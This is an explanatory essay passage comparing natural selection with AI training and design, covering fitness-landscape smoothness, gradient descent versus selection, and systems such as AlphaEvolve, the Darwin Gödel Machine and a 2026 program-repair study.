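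Frank describes two limits. If random variability affects many traits at once, very few individuals will have the right value for every trait, and the average fitness of even the best genotype may fall below the lowest of the original peaks. Learning can also slow evolution by hiding genetic differences. If every genotype can learn the same behaviour equally well, selection cannot favour one over another.

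When developers retrain a model, the recipe resembles a genotype and training resembles learning within a lifetime. Training can compensate for a mediocre choice of architecture, which may help explain why neighbouring architectures often perform similarly. This smoothing helps design as much as selection, because designers can also make an imperfect choice and let training compensate for it. Evolution strategies may smooth the landscape of the weights in a similar way.

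### Why a smooth landscape doesn't favour selection

Smoothness does not necessarily favour selection, even though ruggedness does not automatically favour design. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, exploits a smooth slope much better than selection does. It finds the slope for every weight at once, with only a few times the computation needed to run the model on the same examples, whereas selection gets one score for each variant it tests.

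In a large model, a gradient step can gain far more than a trial of random variation and selection. Suppose a search adds noise of typical size σ to each of d weights and keeps the altered model only if it does better. On an even slope of steepness g, the average gain per trial is about 0.4σg. A gradient step of the same length, σ√d, gains σg√d, because all of it points uphill. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 210,000 times as much. Real slopes curve, so a step that long might overshoot, but the comparison shows how much information a single score leaves out.

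Gradient descent needs a measure whose slope a computer can calculate. Nobody can calculate how each of a model's weights would affect its sales, so developers apply gradients to a substitute, such as the accuracy of next-word predictions. Gradient descent's advantage also shrinks when the only feedback is whether a finished answer was right. Reinforcement learning, like evolution strategies, then has to work from a single score per answer, which may help explain how evolution strategies could compete with it.

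Smoothness does not guarantee fast selection, either. Theorists have shown that selection can need an impractical number of steps to climb a landscape with a single peak, even when there is an uphill route to it from everywhere. A smooth landscape with a reachable peak may therefore still be of little use to a developer.

### Whether gradient training resembles natural selection

Some AI researchers think gradient training closely resembles natural selection, and others think the comparison is misleading. The mathematical case for the resemblance applies when mutations are very small. The accepted mutations then point uphill on average, because their sideways movements are equally likely to go either way and so cancel out. Over many mutations, selection follows the slope like a noisy form of gradient training.

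Critics object that the two processes differ in noise and step size, and that this simple picture leaves out much of real evolution, in which populations split into species, exchange genes and change one another's fitness. Defenders can accept all this and claim only that the processes are alike over short distances.

A more serious objection is that natural selection changes genomes, whereas gradient training adjusts a model's weights directly. Each genome builds a brain that then learns for itself. A brain that adjusted itself only twice a second would make more than a billion adjustments in 20 years, while selection acted on the genome once. Apart from what culture preserves, this learning disappears when the animal dies, but developers can keep the result of training. On this view, training corresponds to an animal's learning, and natural selection corresponds to the choice among training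 recipes.

The two sides are partly describing different things, since the mathematical argument is about how the two searches move and the objection is about what each passes on. For retrained models, which inherit a recipe but not weights, the critics' comparison fits better. Fine-tuned models inherit what their parents learned, which rarely happens through genes. In either case, the resemblance between the two searches is no evidence that the fitness landscape of AI models is smooth, because the mathematical argument assumes it. If neighbouring points on the landscape had unrelated fitness values, neither process would have a slope to follow.

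### Systems that combine foresight with selection

Developers can combine design and selection. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose edits to a program. An automatic test scores each edited program, and the system stores the good ones to use in later attempts. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method uses.

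The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar process to coding agents. Its developers reported that the agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In their comparisons, the full system, which could return to any agent in its archive, did better than a version that always built on the latest agent and a version in which the agent that wrote the changes never improved. On a rugged landscape, the archive lets the system keep working on an agent that is not currently the best, so it can cross a shallow valley without predicting what lies beyond it.

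Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *T-GADE*, tested the effect of letting candidates improve before selection. A language model wrote short programs for packing items into as few bins as possible, with the items arriving one at a time. In one version of the system, a language model then read each program's test results and tried to repair it before the system decided which programs to keep. Both versions had a budget of 400 calls to the language model, including calls for repairs. On new problems, the version with repairs did better in nine of ten paired runs. It used a median of 0.8 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.9 per cent without repairs.

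The repairs resemble learning within a lifetime, except that later programs inherit them. Keeping different kinds of program also helped. In the versions that gave this moderate weight, more than half of the improvements in the lineages were descended from programs that were not the best at the time.

These systems succeed with imperfect foresight because testing filters out bad proposals. They work best on problems where an automatic test is reliable and takes little compute. None of these results compares the full system with blind mutation alone to separate the contribution of foresight from that of selection. Large language models are a much harder case, since a full training run is expensive and no quick test measures competitive success. Fewer trials are possible, so more depends on the quality of each proposal.

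The shape of the landscape and the source of variation thus have to be considered together:

| Landscape | Blind variation with selection | Directed variation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Small improvements accumulate, but each trial gives only one score | Gradients or experience with similar models show which way to go, so progress is much faster |
| Rugged | Small steps may stall early unless high peaks are easy to reach, and long jumps soon stop paying | Large changes can cross valleys if designers can predict interactions; otherwise they work little better than blind jumps |
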